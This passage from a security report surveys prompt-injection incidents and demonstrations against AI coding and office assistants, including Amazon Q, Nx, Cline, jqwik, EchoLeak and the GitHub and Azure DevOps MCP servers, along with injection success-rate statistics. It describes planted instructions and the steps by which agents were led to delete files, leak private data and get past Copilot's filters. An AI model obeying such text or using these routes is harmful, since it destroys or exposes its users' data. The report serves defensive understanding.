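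An agent can help read the logs, preferably in a new session without access to the damaged system. "Which commands deleted files, and which paths did they name?" is a better question than "Why did you do it?" because the user can check the answer against the log. The answer may still be incomplete. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the records and a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims in other agents' reports, it caught about 60% of them. A version with detailed instructions on what to check caught 87%.

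Finally, a person should inspect the data directly, using an account that can only read. For a customer database, a first query could be:

```sql
SELECT count(*), max(created_at) FROM customers;
```

This returns the number of customers and the date of the newest one. After a restore like Crane's first one, the newest date would be three months old, even if the total looked plausible. A count also can't distinguish real customers from invented ones, so the person should look up a sample of the customers in a source the agent couldn't change, such as the payment company's records. Crane found customers there who were missing from his restored database.

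## Injected instructions in coding assistants

Nobody wanted the data destroyed in the incidents described so far. But an outsider can also cause a deletion or theft by planting instructions that a coding assistant will receive. Attackers have tried this with several popular tools since July 2025, and one programmer did it to the users of his own software as a protest.

### Why a model can mistake data for an instruction

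Databases once had a similar problem. A website may build a database command by pasting in a name that a visitor typed. If the name contains a quotation mark, the database may treat the mark as the end of the name and run whatever follows as part of the command. Programmers prevent this attack, called SQL injection, by sending the command and the name separately. The database interprets the command with a blank where the name belongs and only then fills in the blank, so nothing in the name can change the command.

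The security company Snyk compares prompt injection to this attack in *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026). But a language model has no separate stage in which it fixes the command before it sees the data. The harness joins the system message $s$, the user's request $u$ and the outside text $d$ into one sequence, and the model calculates the probability of its next token $y$ from the whole of it:

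$$P(y \mid s \,\Vert\, u \,\Vert\, d).$$

The sign $\Vert$ means that one text follows another. Training a model to give some message roles more weight than others makes it less likely to obey $d$, but can't rule that out the way a database can.

A model also can't ignore every instruction in the material it reads, because programming depends on them. A project's setup notes list the commands that install it, and an error message often names the command that will fix the error. A user who asks an agent to get a project running wants it to follow both. The agent may not be able to tell from the wording whether an instruction is helpful or hostile, because that depends on who wrote it and what happens if the agent obeys.

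Tenet Security, a company that sells protection for AI agents, calls the problem "a limitation of the models themselves" in *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026). A prompt can tell an agent to ignore untrusted data, but that warning is only more text in the model's input. Muncaster (2026) reports in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* that agents in Tenet's tests ran planted commands despite such warnings.

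### Where outside text comes in

A coding assistant meets text from strangers during ordinary work, often without the user opening the same text.

| Place | Who can write there | How the text reaches the model |
|---|---|---|
| Repository (a project's stored code and documents) | Its contributors, or whoever published it | The agent reads setup notes, code comments and configuration files. |
| Issues and proposed code changes | On a public project, usually anyone with an account | The agent reads them to sort reports or review code. |
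| Error logs | Sometimes anyone who can send the service an error report | The agent fetches the log through an MCP server. |
| Package output | The package's maintainer, or someone with the maintainer's credentials | The package prints text while the agent builds or tests the project. |
| Tool descriptions | The tool's author | The harness adds them to the prompt along with the tool. |

*Protestware for coding agents* (2026) lists other package text that can end up in an agent's prompt and that few developers would see as a way to attack their machines, including warnings about outdated functions and the short description in a public package registry.

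Tool descriptions are in the prompt from the start, so a malicious one could influence a session even if the agent never uses the tool.

Rules files, which hold a project's standing instructions for agents, are an especially useful target for attackers. In a 2025 demonstration, the security company Pillar Security hid prompts in a rules file for GitHub Copilot and Cursor. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) reports that the hidden text could make the assistants add security weaknesses to a developer's code. A planted rule would persist through compaction because rules files do.

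### A wiping prompt in Amazon Q

Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant from AWS, has an extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code. In July 2025, an attacker added code to this extension to make the assistant wipe users' computers and cloud accounts, but the attack failed.

According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the extension's build system used a GitHub token with an inappropriate scope. The attacker used that token to add code to the extension's public repository, and the release process automatically included the code in version 1.84.0. With a read-only token, the attacker could not have added the code this way.

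The added code started Amazon Q's command-line tool and gave it a prompt asking for commands that would wipe the machine and the user's cloud resources, according to JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025). The code itself contained no deletion commands. The assistant would have received the prompt as a request from its user, so any training to distrust tool output would not have applied. The model could have refused only because of what the prompt asked for.

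AWS inspected the planted code and found that a syntax error had kept it from running. The company revoked and replaced the token, removed the code and released version 1.85.0. It also withdrew version 1.84.0 and told customers to remove any copies, including versions that other developers had adapted, because the code was still in them.

AWS became more forthcoming over a few days. In a 23 July update quoted by SC Media, it referred to a code change that somebody had "attempted". By 25 July, AWS had acknowledged in its bulletin that the malicious code had been distributed with the extension.

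A person who claimed responsibility told the news site 404 Media that they had proposed a change to the repository on 13 July and received "admin credentials on a silver platter". The release containing the prompt came out on 17 July. The person said the wiper was "designed to be defective", as a warning and a test of whether Amazon would admit to poor security.

AWS's finding is consistent with either a deliberate defect or an ordinary programming mistake. An attacker whose attempt had failed would also have a reason to call the failure intentional. AWS's bulletin doesn't address the motive, so the only support for the claim that the defect was deliberate is the attacker's word.

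SC Media reported more than 964,000 installations, a figure it took from the extension's download page. This is the total since the extension first appeared there, not the number of people who received version 1.84.0. AWS said that no customer resources were affected, and JFrog repeated this, citing Amazon. It is unclear whether the assistant would have obeyed the prompt if the code had run.

### The Nx packages

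A month later, attackers used the same idea in code that worked, and caused harm. Nx is a set of tools for building software, installed about six million times a week. On 26 August 2025, malicious versions of several Nx packages appeared on npm, the public registry from which JavaScript developers install code. Most of what is known about the break-in comes from *S1ngularity*, the Nx team's own account, written by Strumpflohner.

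The attackers got in through an automated GitHub job that Nx used to check the titles of proposed code changes. The job pasted each title into a shell command, so when the attackers submitted a title containing commands, the job ran them with the repository's permissions. This was the same old mistake that allows SQL injection, and exploiting it did not require deceiving a model.

The job's token could change the repository because Nx still had GitHub's old, broad default permissions. GitHub had narrowed the default in February 2023, but only for new repositories. The attackers used the token to replace a script on a separate branch, then started Nx's publishing job on that branch. Their script copied the npm token, which let them publish packages directly.

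A script in the malicious Nx packages ran as soon as a developer installed them. It searched the machine for passwords, keys and cryptocurrency wallets and uploaded what it found to a public GitHub repository. It also looked for Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q. If it found one, the script started the assistant with settings that bypass the usual permission checks and prompted it to search for sensitive files, according to Snyk's *Weaponizing AI coding agents for malware in the Nx malicious package*.

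Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* relates this to "living off the land", a technique in which intruders use trusted programs already on a machine. Approval prompts don't stop an intruder who can start the assistant with them turned off.

The script ran only on Linux and macOS, according to Wiz's *s1ngularity* (2025). The script also added a shutdown command to the files a terminal loads when it opens, so opening a new terminal could turn the computer off.

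The packages were available for four hours according to Strumpflohner, or just over five according to Kurmi (2025), writing for the security company StepSecurity.

The number of infected machines is harder to establish. *The s1ngularity npm Attack* (2025), a post on a personal blog, gives totals of 2,180 GitHub accounts, 7,200 repositories and 2,349 stolen credentials, but no count of machines. One developer may have several computers, and one stolen token can expose many repositories. *Malicious Nx packages used in two waves of supply chain attack* reports that somebody used stolen tokens to make private repositories public in a second wave. The repository total may therefore include some that were never on an infected machine.

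The theft is well established, but nobody has shown how much of it depended on the assistants. The blog's subtitle attributes all 2,180 compromised accounts to the victims' "own AI assistants," but the script also collected credentials by ordinary means, and Strumpflohner writes only that it "attempted to use" the AI tools.

### The Cline release

Cline is an open-source coding assistant with more than five million installations. On 21 December 2025, its developers set up an agent, based on Claude, to answer new issues on GitHub, where users report bugs. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and the agent could run shell commands. In its *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline acknowledged that this amounted to giving every GitHub user shell access.

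In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan explains how he found the weakness that month. The harness inserted each issue's title directly into the agent's prompt. In a copy of the repository, Khan wrote a title that looked like an error message and described a helper program the agent supposedly had to install first. Claude Opus 4.5 installed it in every test. A package can run code during installation, so the model had no chance to inspect that code before it ran.

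Khan's test was a demonstration, and by itself the flaw gave an attacker little. The agent's GitHub token could read the repository and write to issues, but it could not change the code or publish a release. Khan worked out that an attacker could reach the release system through a cache, a store of downloaded components that different automated jobs share:

1. The attacker's code fills the cache with junk, and GitHub removes the genuine entries to make room.
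2. The code saves altered components under the names that Cline's nightly release job expects.
3. The nightly job loads the altered components and runs them.
4. The code inside them copies the tokens that the job uses to publish Cline.

GitHub had made the first step easier a month before Cline introduced its agent. Until 20 November 2025, GitHub removed excess cache entries once every 24 hours. It then began removing them as soon as a repository's cache passed 10 GB, so one run of the agent was enough to complete that step. The tokens for Cline's nightly test versions could also publish its ordinary releases.

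Khan reported this to Cline on 1 January 2026 and tried several more times to reach the company. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes. Its staff then replaced the publishing tokens, but they deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. The management page they used to check their work showed no active tokens because it didn't list the exposed one.

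On 10 February, an anonymous person wrote to Khan claiming to have working credentials for Cline. Khan told Cline, which replied the next day that it had revoked every earlier token. But one token still worked, and on 17 February somebody used it to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. That version installed OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's mail the same month.

This counts as actual harm, though it was limited. The release was available for about eight hours, and the Cline program in it was identical to the previous version. The official advisory rated the incident as low severity. Rizwan describes OpenClaw as legitimate software that poses no security risk, but Snyk, which has a partnership with Cline, notes that OpenClaw can run commands and access files, and that an intruder could use such an agent after a break-in.

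Cline has confirmed that the token was misused. A prompt injection likely led to its theft, but this isn't certain. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), quoting a blog by the company grith.ai, presents the injection as fact. Khan found signs that somebody had tampered with Cline's cache between 31 January and 3 February, perhaps with a tool Khan himself had published. He called the issue agent "the most obvious path" but wrote that the first step was unclear. Rizwan explains how the injection could work but doesn't identify a GitHub issue that carried it out, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* uses the word "reportedly".

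The figure of 4,000 machines in LWN's headline is also doubtful, since the text below it refers to about 4,000 downloads. *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* attributes the download figure to StepSecurity. The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action* reports it as "roughly 4,000 developer systems".

The download count is a poor measure of how many machines were affected, because an automated build may download the same package many times and some developers stop packages from running scripts during installation. Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, which confirms that the release affected some machines, but the number is unknown and could be well below 4,000.

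Cline has since removed its issue agents and says any future automation of this kind will be read-only and have no shell access. Its release jobs no longer use the cache or a permanent npm token. When staff replace a credential, they now have to test that the old one has stopped working.

Letting only trusted users start the agent would have reduced the risk but not eliminated it. The Next Web describes a flaw in the Anthropic software that Cline's agent used. One way to exploit it is to edit a trusted user's issue after the job has started but before Claude reads it. The article says an attacker could have done this to Anthropic's own project, so it belongs with the demonstrations.

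### A protest hidden in jqwik's output

jqwik is a library for testing Java programs. Its developer, Johannes Link, opposes generative AI, and in May 2026 he made the library print a sentence telling its reader to disregard previous instructions and delete all jqwik tests and code. In *The Jqwik Anti-AI Affair* (2026), he describes it as "a source of irritation to agentic users of the library".

The change was in version 1.10.0, released on 25 May 2026. Link, Snyk and *Protestware for coding agents* all give this date. The code had been public on GitHub since 23 May, when Link began work on it.

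The library printed the sentence on every test run, followed by control codes that make a terminal erase the line, so a person watching would see nothing unusual. Logs and agent harnesses usually capture the characters without erasing anything, so the sentence stayed in the text sent to the model. An agent asked to fix a failing test would read this output.

Ramon Batllet, a Java developer, noticed the line after an automatic update and reported it on 27 May. Jacobs reports in *A Java library just tried to trick AI coding agents* that Batllet wrote that Claude had identified and ignored the instruction. That is encouraging, but it is one user's report about one agent, and a crude command to delete everything is easier to recognise than a plausible installation step. According to Jacobs's headline, the trick "almost worked", but the article gives no example of an agent that obeyed, and no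 deletion is known.

Link defended the line as "openly communicated resistance". He had changed the project's contributor rules in 2023 to ban generative AI, and had announced the new release on Mastodon, a social network. He objects to generative AI's energy use, electronic waste, misinformation and treatment of intellectual property. OSnews took his side and complained that the person who raised the matter had flooded the project with four very long AI-written posts.

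Batllet accepted Link's wish to keep agents away but objected to the method. The instruction had no opt-out and did not ask the agent to warn its user first. Batllet wrote that if an agent obeyed, the harm would fall on "the human operator downstream", since the agent has no interests of its own. HD Moore, chief executive of the security company runZero, said that the line "just seems mean". He pointed out that it was hidden and applied to tests the users had written themselves.

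The two sides also disagree about how open Link was. He says the release notes included a warning from the start, while Snyk reports that the first notes didn't mention the hidden behaviour. *Protestware for coding agents* quotes release notes that "strongly discouraged" using the new version with coding agents. Both accounts could be right, because a developer could read that warning without learning that the library contained an instruction for agents to delete files.

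Link says he hid the line because he didn't want to see it himself. Whatever his reason, hiding it weakens his defence more than anything else. Anyone who read the source code could find the line, but many projects install minor updates automatically, and erasing it from the output took away users' most likely chance to notice it and stop the agent.

Programmers have put political protests into software before. In 2022, the developer of two popular packages, colors and faker, replaced their code with infinite loops. Two months later, another package, node-ipc, began overwriting files on computers with Russian or Belarusian internet addresses. Other packages displayed anti-war messages. *Protestware for coding agents* describes jqwik as closest to the packages that displayed messages, because it only printed text, but also as the first such protest aimed at a program instead of a person.

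Security scanners are poorly suited to detecting this. They look for suspicious network connections, file changes and disguised code, whereas jqwik only printed an English sentence. Checking who published the release would not have exposed the problem either, because the legitimate developer released it in the normal way.

Link soon released version 1.10.1, described in *When the maintainer is the attacker*. Its new text tells AI agents not to use the library and to ignore its test results, and the library no longer hides this text by default. This lets Link make his objection without asking for a deletion, but an agent that obeyed would disregard genuine test failures.

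### The Tenet and 0DIN demonstrations

In June 2026, Tenet Security was one of two security groups to demonstrate attacks that used plausible technical advice. It sent fake error reports to Sentry, a service that collects errors from apps, using a key that websites publish by design. Each report contained a command presented as Sentry's own recommended fix. Tenet reported an 85% success rate in controlled tests with agents including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, and counted 2,388 exposed organisations. SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* says assistants at more than 100 companies ran the test code, while Tenet's own summary refers to more than 100 agents. All these figures come from Tenet. According to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, Sentry called the problem "technically not defensible" and blocked one piece of text.

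The other demonstration came from 0DIN, Mozilla's AI security programme. In *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) built a project that failed until the user ran a setup command. Claude Code ran it, and the setup script fetched a hidden command from the internet that gave the researchers control of the machine. They stress that the project contained no malicious code, but a careful reader could have spotted that its script ran whatever text it received from outside. A person who followed the same setup notes would also have given the researchers control.

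## Assistants that read email, documents and private repositories

An attacker needs only an email address to send text to an assistant that reads email, whereas text meant for a coding assistant has to be planted in a public project, a package or an error log. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, calls an email tool "a perfect source of untrusted content" because an attacker can write to the assistant directly.

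The same inbox holds private data, such as contracts, pay letters and password-reset links for other accounts. An assistant that can reply to or forward messages can also send this data out. Even an assistant that can't send mail may be able to show a web image in its answer, and loading the image sends a request that can carry this data to the image's host.

Many office assistants search the user's mail and files for passages relevant to a question and add them to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The search may return a message the user has never opened. The model can then mistake the message's contents for instructions, as coding assistants do with planted issues.

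### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using an employee's mail, documents and chats. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw that let an outsider steal such data by sending one email. Its number in the public catalogue of software flaws is CVE-2025-32711. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack, largely from Aim's own account:

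1. The attacker sends an employee an email that looks like normal business and contains instructions for Copilot.
2. The employee later asks Copilot about something else, such as the progress of a project. Copilot's search retrieves the email along with internal material.
3. Copilot follows the instructions and writes private details into the web address of an image in its answer.
4. The app that displays the answer tries to load the image, and the request carries the details to the attacker's server.

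The image doesn't have to exist, because a server can record every address requested from it. An address containing a salary figure therefore reveals the salary. The employee would have seen at most a broken image.

Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the employee doesn't have to click on anything. An earlier Copilot flaw, found in February 2024, also began with an email, but the user had to click a link before any data was sent out. Microsoft fixed it that July, according to *Trust No AI* (2024).

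Microsoft had built defences against this kind of attack. A classifier looked for injected instructions, a filter removed outside links from answers, and a browser rule limited which sites images could load from. Aim's researchers got past all of them. They satisfied the browser rule by sending the request through an approved Microsoft service, which then contacted the attacker's server.

The classifier and the link filter therefore failed. The other parts worked as designed: the mail system delivered a message, the search found text the employee was allowed to read, the app loaded an image, and the Microsoft service fetched an address. No part of the system checked whether text from an outsider had caused private data to leave.

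Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (high), according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Aim had reported it in January 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May, before the public disclosure on 11 June. Microsoft said that no attacker had exploited the flaw and that customers did not need to do anything, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Microsoft runs the service and is well placed to look for signs of an attack, but no outside investigator has published a check of its statement.

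Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, meaning that it worked on a commercial product, not that a criminal used it. Aim's researchers called it the first zero-click AI vulnerability, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Willison (2025) described it as an extended version of data-stealing attacks already seen in a dozen products.

### A public issue and a private repository

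Two weeks before the EchoLeak disclosure, the Zurich company Invariant Labs demonstrated a leak that worked without breaking a filter. Its *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) concerns GitHub's official MCP server, which lets an agent read issues, open files and propose code changes through the user's account.

The researchers set up a GitHub account with a public repository for a Pac-Man game and several private repositories. Anyone on GitHub could file an issue on the game, and the researchers filed one containing instructions for an agent. They then asked Claude 4 Opus, running in Anthropic's Claude Desktop app, to look at the game's open issues. Claude read the planted issue, collected information from the private repositories and put it in a pull request (a proposed code change) on the game's public repository, where anyone could read about the account holder's private projects, salary and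 plan to move to South America.

GitHub's server had permission to carry out all these calls. Heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* confirms that the demonstration didn't exploit a bug in the server, which could reach private material because it worked through the user's account. Invariant argues that GitHub therefore can't solve the problem by patching the server.

A token limited to the game's repository would have prevented the leak. Invariant also proposes a rule, enforced by software that it sells, under which an agent may use only one repository per session. If $\text{repo}(c)$ is the repository named in tool call $c$, the rule requires

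$$\text{repo}(c_1) = \text{repo}(c_2)$$

for any two repository calls in the session. The agent could still have read the planted issue, but the software would have blocked its first attempt to open a private repository. The rule would also block a legitimate request to copy a fix from one project to another.

Claude Desktop asks the user to approve each tool call by default. Invariant says many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. DevClass's *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* notes that developers can avoid the leak by checking the agent's proposed actions.

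Invariant says the weakness affects any agent that uses the server, whatever its model. An agent with a different model would have the same permissions, but it might ignore the same issue. Invariant's experiments focused on Claude Desktop, and it gives no success rate.

### A comment that only the agent could see

In July 2026 the security company Manifold Security reported a similar leak through Microsoft's MCP server for Azure DevOps, a Microsoft service where companies store code, run automated jobs called pipelines and keep internal wikis. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Azure DevOps MCP Flaw Lets Hidden PR Comments Hijack AI Review* (2026) describes the leak in detail.

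In Manifold's demonstration, the attacker could contribute to one project and opened a pull request there. The description contained an HTML comment, a piece of text that web pages don't display. A reviewer looking at the page would have seen an ordinary description, but the MCP server gave the agent the full text. When the reviewer asked for a review, the agent did three things with the reviewer's credentials:

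1. It started a pipeline in a different project.
2. It read a confidential wiki page that the attacker had no right to open.
3. It posted the page's contents as a comment on the pull request, where the attacker could read them.

Manifold got the same result with Claude Code and with Copilot CLI, a coding assistant for the terminal. The reviewer's permissions covered every call. The researchers wrote that the problem was "the sequence and intent, driven by text that a human never saw."

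Microsoft had already added a partial defence to this server, called spotlighting, which puts markers around outside text to help the model distinguish it from instructions. The tools that fetch wiki pages and build logs added the markers, but the tool that fetches a pull request did not. Spotlighting makes injection harder but does not rule it out, so the injection might have worked even with the markers.

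The attack works only if the reviewer has more access than the attacker and lets the agent run tools without asking for approval. Manifold considers the difference in access normal, since reviewers are often senior to the people whose work they check. Microsoft said the attacker also needs write access to a project, and a second person has to run an AI tool on the planted text. It advised customers to review proposed changes before giving them to an AI tool, but a reviewer who does this in the web interface still won't see the comment.

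Microsoft did not say whether it would change the code. On 21 July The Hacker News found no fixed release, no CVE number and no public report of an attack outside Manifold's tests. Manifold had tested only the version of the server that runs on a user's own machine, but it told The Hacker News that the cause was in code unrelated to how the agent connects.

### The lethal trifecta

Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can access private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can send data out. He argues that an attacker can easily trick such an agent into stealing its user's data. In May 2025, his *GitHub MCP Exploited* applied the term to Invariant's demonstration, and it also fits the other two cases.

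| Case | Private data | Untrusted content | Way to send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | The employee's mail and files | An email from outside the company | An image address that the app loaded automatically |
| GitHub MCP | Private repositories | An issue on a public repository | A pull request that anyone could read |
| Azure DevOps MCP | A wiki page in another project | A hidden comment in a pull request | A visible comment on the same pull request |

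Only EchoLeak sent data to a server that the attacker controlled. In the GitHub and Azure DevOps demonstrations, the agent posted the data on the service it was already using, so a firewall that allowed only that service would not have stopped the leak. Researchers at Miggo Security found that Google's assistant Gemini could leak data in a similar way, a flaw that has since been fixed. A planted calendar invitation made Gemini copy private meetings into a new event, which the attacker could read under many companies' calendar settings, according to The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026).

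Willison observes that companies have usually responded to such findings by blocking the route the data took out. Microsoft's experience with Copilot shows how hard it is to block every route. The team that found EchoLeak, now at Cato Networks, later described three more zero-click leaks, collectively called ReLeak. In one, Microsoft's search engine Bing fetched an image whose address contained the stolen data. In another, Copilot wrote a document containing a link, which Microsoft's own background systems opened. In the third, code that Copilot ran in a supposedly isolated environment contacted an outside server. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Microsoft patched all three between September and November 2026.

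A user who connects several MCP tools may create the trifecta without noticing. A mail tool and a web tool may each be carefully built, but together they let a stranger's email reach an agent that can visit any web address. Neither tool's developer can fix this alone, because the user chose the combination.

### Why deletion needs no way out

Willison's definition concerns the theft of data, and a deletion doesn't send anything to the attacker. Let $P$ mean that an agent can read private data, $U$ that it reads untrusted text, $E$ that it can send data out, and $W$ that it can change or delete things. An attacker who relies on planted text then needs

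$$P \wedge U \wedge E \text{ for theft}, \qquad U \wedge W \text{ for destruction},$$

where $\wedge$ means "and".

An assistant that looks safe by the trifecta test can still be tricked into deleting data. Suppose a mail-sorting assistant can read, archive and delete messages but can't send any, load images or visit websites, so the trifecta is incomplete. A stranger could email it an instruction to delete every message from the user's bank, and if the model obeyed, the messages would be gone. The attacker wouldn't need to read them or even learn that the attack had worked. OpenClaw also needed only permission to delete when it deleted Summer Yue's mail, though no attacker was involved.

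In Willison's example, a hostile email tells an assistant to forward password-reset messages to a stranger and then delete them from the inbox, which would hide the theft. An assistant that cannot send data to outsiders could not forward the messages, but it could still delete them.

Security specialists often divide harm into losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability, the "CIA triad" in the full title of *Trust No AI*. The trifecta covers only confidentiality. Deleting or altering data damages integrity and availability, so someone who checks an agent only for the trifecta can miss those risks.

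In the Azure DevOps demonstration, the agent took an action of this kind when it started a pipeline in another project before leaking anything. A pipeline that released software or changed a database could have done damage even if the final comment had been blocked. Invariant's rule of one repository per session would not prevent all damage either, because a planted issue could still direct an agent to delete files in the same repository.

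An attacker can also do harm through an assistant that can't change anything, by making it mislead its user. Mynavi News' *Copilotにフィッシング攻撃のリスクが判明、AIがだまされる時代に* (2026) describes tests by Permiso Security in which crafted emails altered Copilot's responses to the user. Copilot sometimes ignored or refused the instructions in the emails, and the version in Microsoft Teams was the most susceptible of the three that Permiso reported on. People trained to distrust strange emails may still trust a summary from their employer's assistant.

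### Attacks on real users

Criminals have begun hiding instructions for AI assistants in emails. In October 2026 the security company Barracuda described phishing emails with a password-protected attachment and hidden text that could make the reader's AI assistant present the message as legitimate or urgent. This might draw attention to an email the reader would otherwise have overlooked. Barracuda also described an invoice email whose hidden text told the assistant to list a change to a supplier's payment details as a priority task. An employee who acted on the assistant's summary could have paid the attacker.

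Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* calls these real-world examples, but Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was. The article mentions no confirmed victim and doesn't establish that any assistant obeyed the hidden instructions.

Businesses have also planted instructions for commercial gain. In February 2026 Microsoft reported more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies, hidden behind website buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". When a user clicked a button, the prompt was designed to make their assistant remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Thwarts AI Prompt Injection Attacks Aimed To Manipulate AI Engines* (2026) reports that the trick worked against several assistants, including Copilot and ChatGPT. This case is the clearest 2026 example of outsiders manipulating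 real users' assistants, but it involved biased advice, not stolen or deleted data.

Most published cases of data theft through email and office assistants are still researchers' demonstrations. Cato knew of no customers affected by ReLeak. *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) reports that SearchLeak, another Copilot flaw made public in June 2026, "could have enabled" theft after one click. None of these 2026 reports identifies a person or company that lost data because an assistant obeyed a planted message, although there may be victims who haven't noticed or come forward.

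Some attacks would be hard for a victim to notice. In a 2025 demonstration called ShadowLeak, an email with invisible instructions made ChatGPT's Deep Research agent search a connected Gmail account and send what it found to an outside address. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the request that sent the data came from OpenAI's servers, so it might not have appeared in the user's browser or in an employer's monitoring of its own computers. An employer investigating such a theft would probably need OpenAI's logs.

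## Designs that limit what injected text can do

Developers have two ways to protect an agent from text that a stranger has planted in its email, documents or code. They can train the model to refuse instructions in such text, or they can limit what the agent can do after reading it. Models became much better at refusing these instructions during 2026. Limits still work when the model follows the planted instructions, but they also interfere with legitimate tasks.

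### How often models still obey

The security company Gray Swan ran a large public competition in hijacking agents, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The organisers gave each agent an ordinary task, such as checking for urgent emails, and let participants write one piece of text that the agent would read. Participants knew the exact harmful action they had to cause, saw how the agent responded and could try again. In most scenarios, the agent's final reply also had to show no sign of the attack.

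The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was lower in coding scenarios (2.51%) than in scenarios where agents used tools for jobs such as shopping or banking (4.82%). Even Opus 4.5 carried out the harmful action in 13 of 37 scenarios. Employees of several AI companies co-wrote the paper, but participants didn't know which model they were attacking. Dziemian and colleagues consider the rates an upper bound for attacks of this length, because a real attacker rarely sees the agent's whole conversation.

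AI companies publish similar figures in their system cards. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded without extra safeguards around the model. VentureBeat reported the figures for Opus 4.6 and the coding result for Opus 4.8. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes most of the others from Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.

| Model | Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
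|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 0% | 0% over 200 attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% by the 200th |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding | 7.03% | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark | | 5.5% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan benchmark | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 |

The rows aren't all comparable. According to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), the Gray Swan benchmark contained 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios, which suggests that the attacks were fixed and not adapted to Opus 5. VentureBeat reports that the coding test of Opus 4.8 used an automated attacker that did adapt. That attacker succeeded more often in one attempt than the benchmark's attacks did in 15, although the scenarios also differed.

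Extra safeguards helped by different amounts. They reduced the attack success rate in coding for Opus 4.8 from 7.03% to 2.09%, but even with safeguards, an attacker with 200 attempts at Opus 4.6's graphical interface succeeded 57.1% of the time. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios with safeguards on. The rate without them was 3.7%, according to The Space Lab. If the 129 scenarios are a fair sample, the true rate with safeguards could be as high as about 2.3%.

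OpenAI's results show that planted text is much harder to resist than direct commands. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of attacks in which the user tried to override higher-ranking instructions, but on 3.77% of attacks hidden in material that the agent read, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol was 97.13% robust to hidden instructions (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*), which means that nearly 3 in every 100 attempts still succeeded.

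### Why a low rate may not be low enough

An attacker needs to succeed only once. If each attempt has an independent probability $p$ of success, the probability of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. An attacker can easily send a mail assistant 100 emails, or send one email to each of 100 people who use the same assistant.

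Real attempts aren't independent. In an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If attempts were independent, the rates would be 38% for ten and more than 99% for 100. The gap probably arises because some scenarios are easy to attack and others are nearly immune, so repeated attempts on the nearly immune ones gain little.

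An attacker who learns from each failure can also do better than the formula predicts. In the public competition, successes against each model grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants didn't run out of attacks that worked.

In June 2026, Willison discussed a public challenge in which some 6,000 attempts to hijack an agent had all failed. If those attempts were a random sample of possible attacks, the true success rate would probably be below 0.05%, but a more skilled attacker might try something nobody in the challenge had tried. Willison still advised against using an agent anywhere an injection could cause irreversible damage.

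### Defences against attackers who adapt

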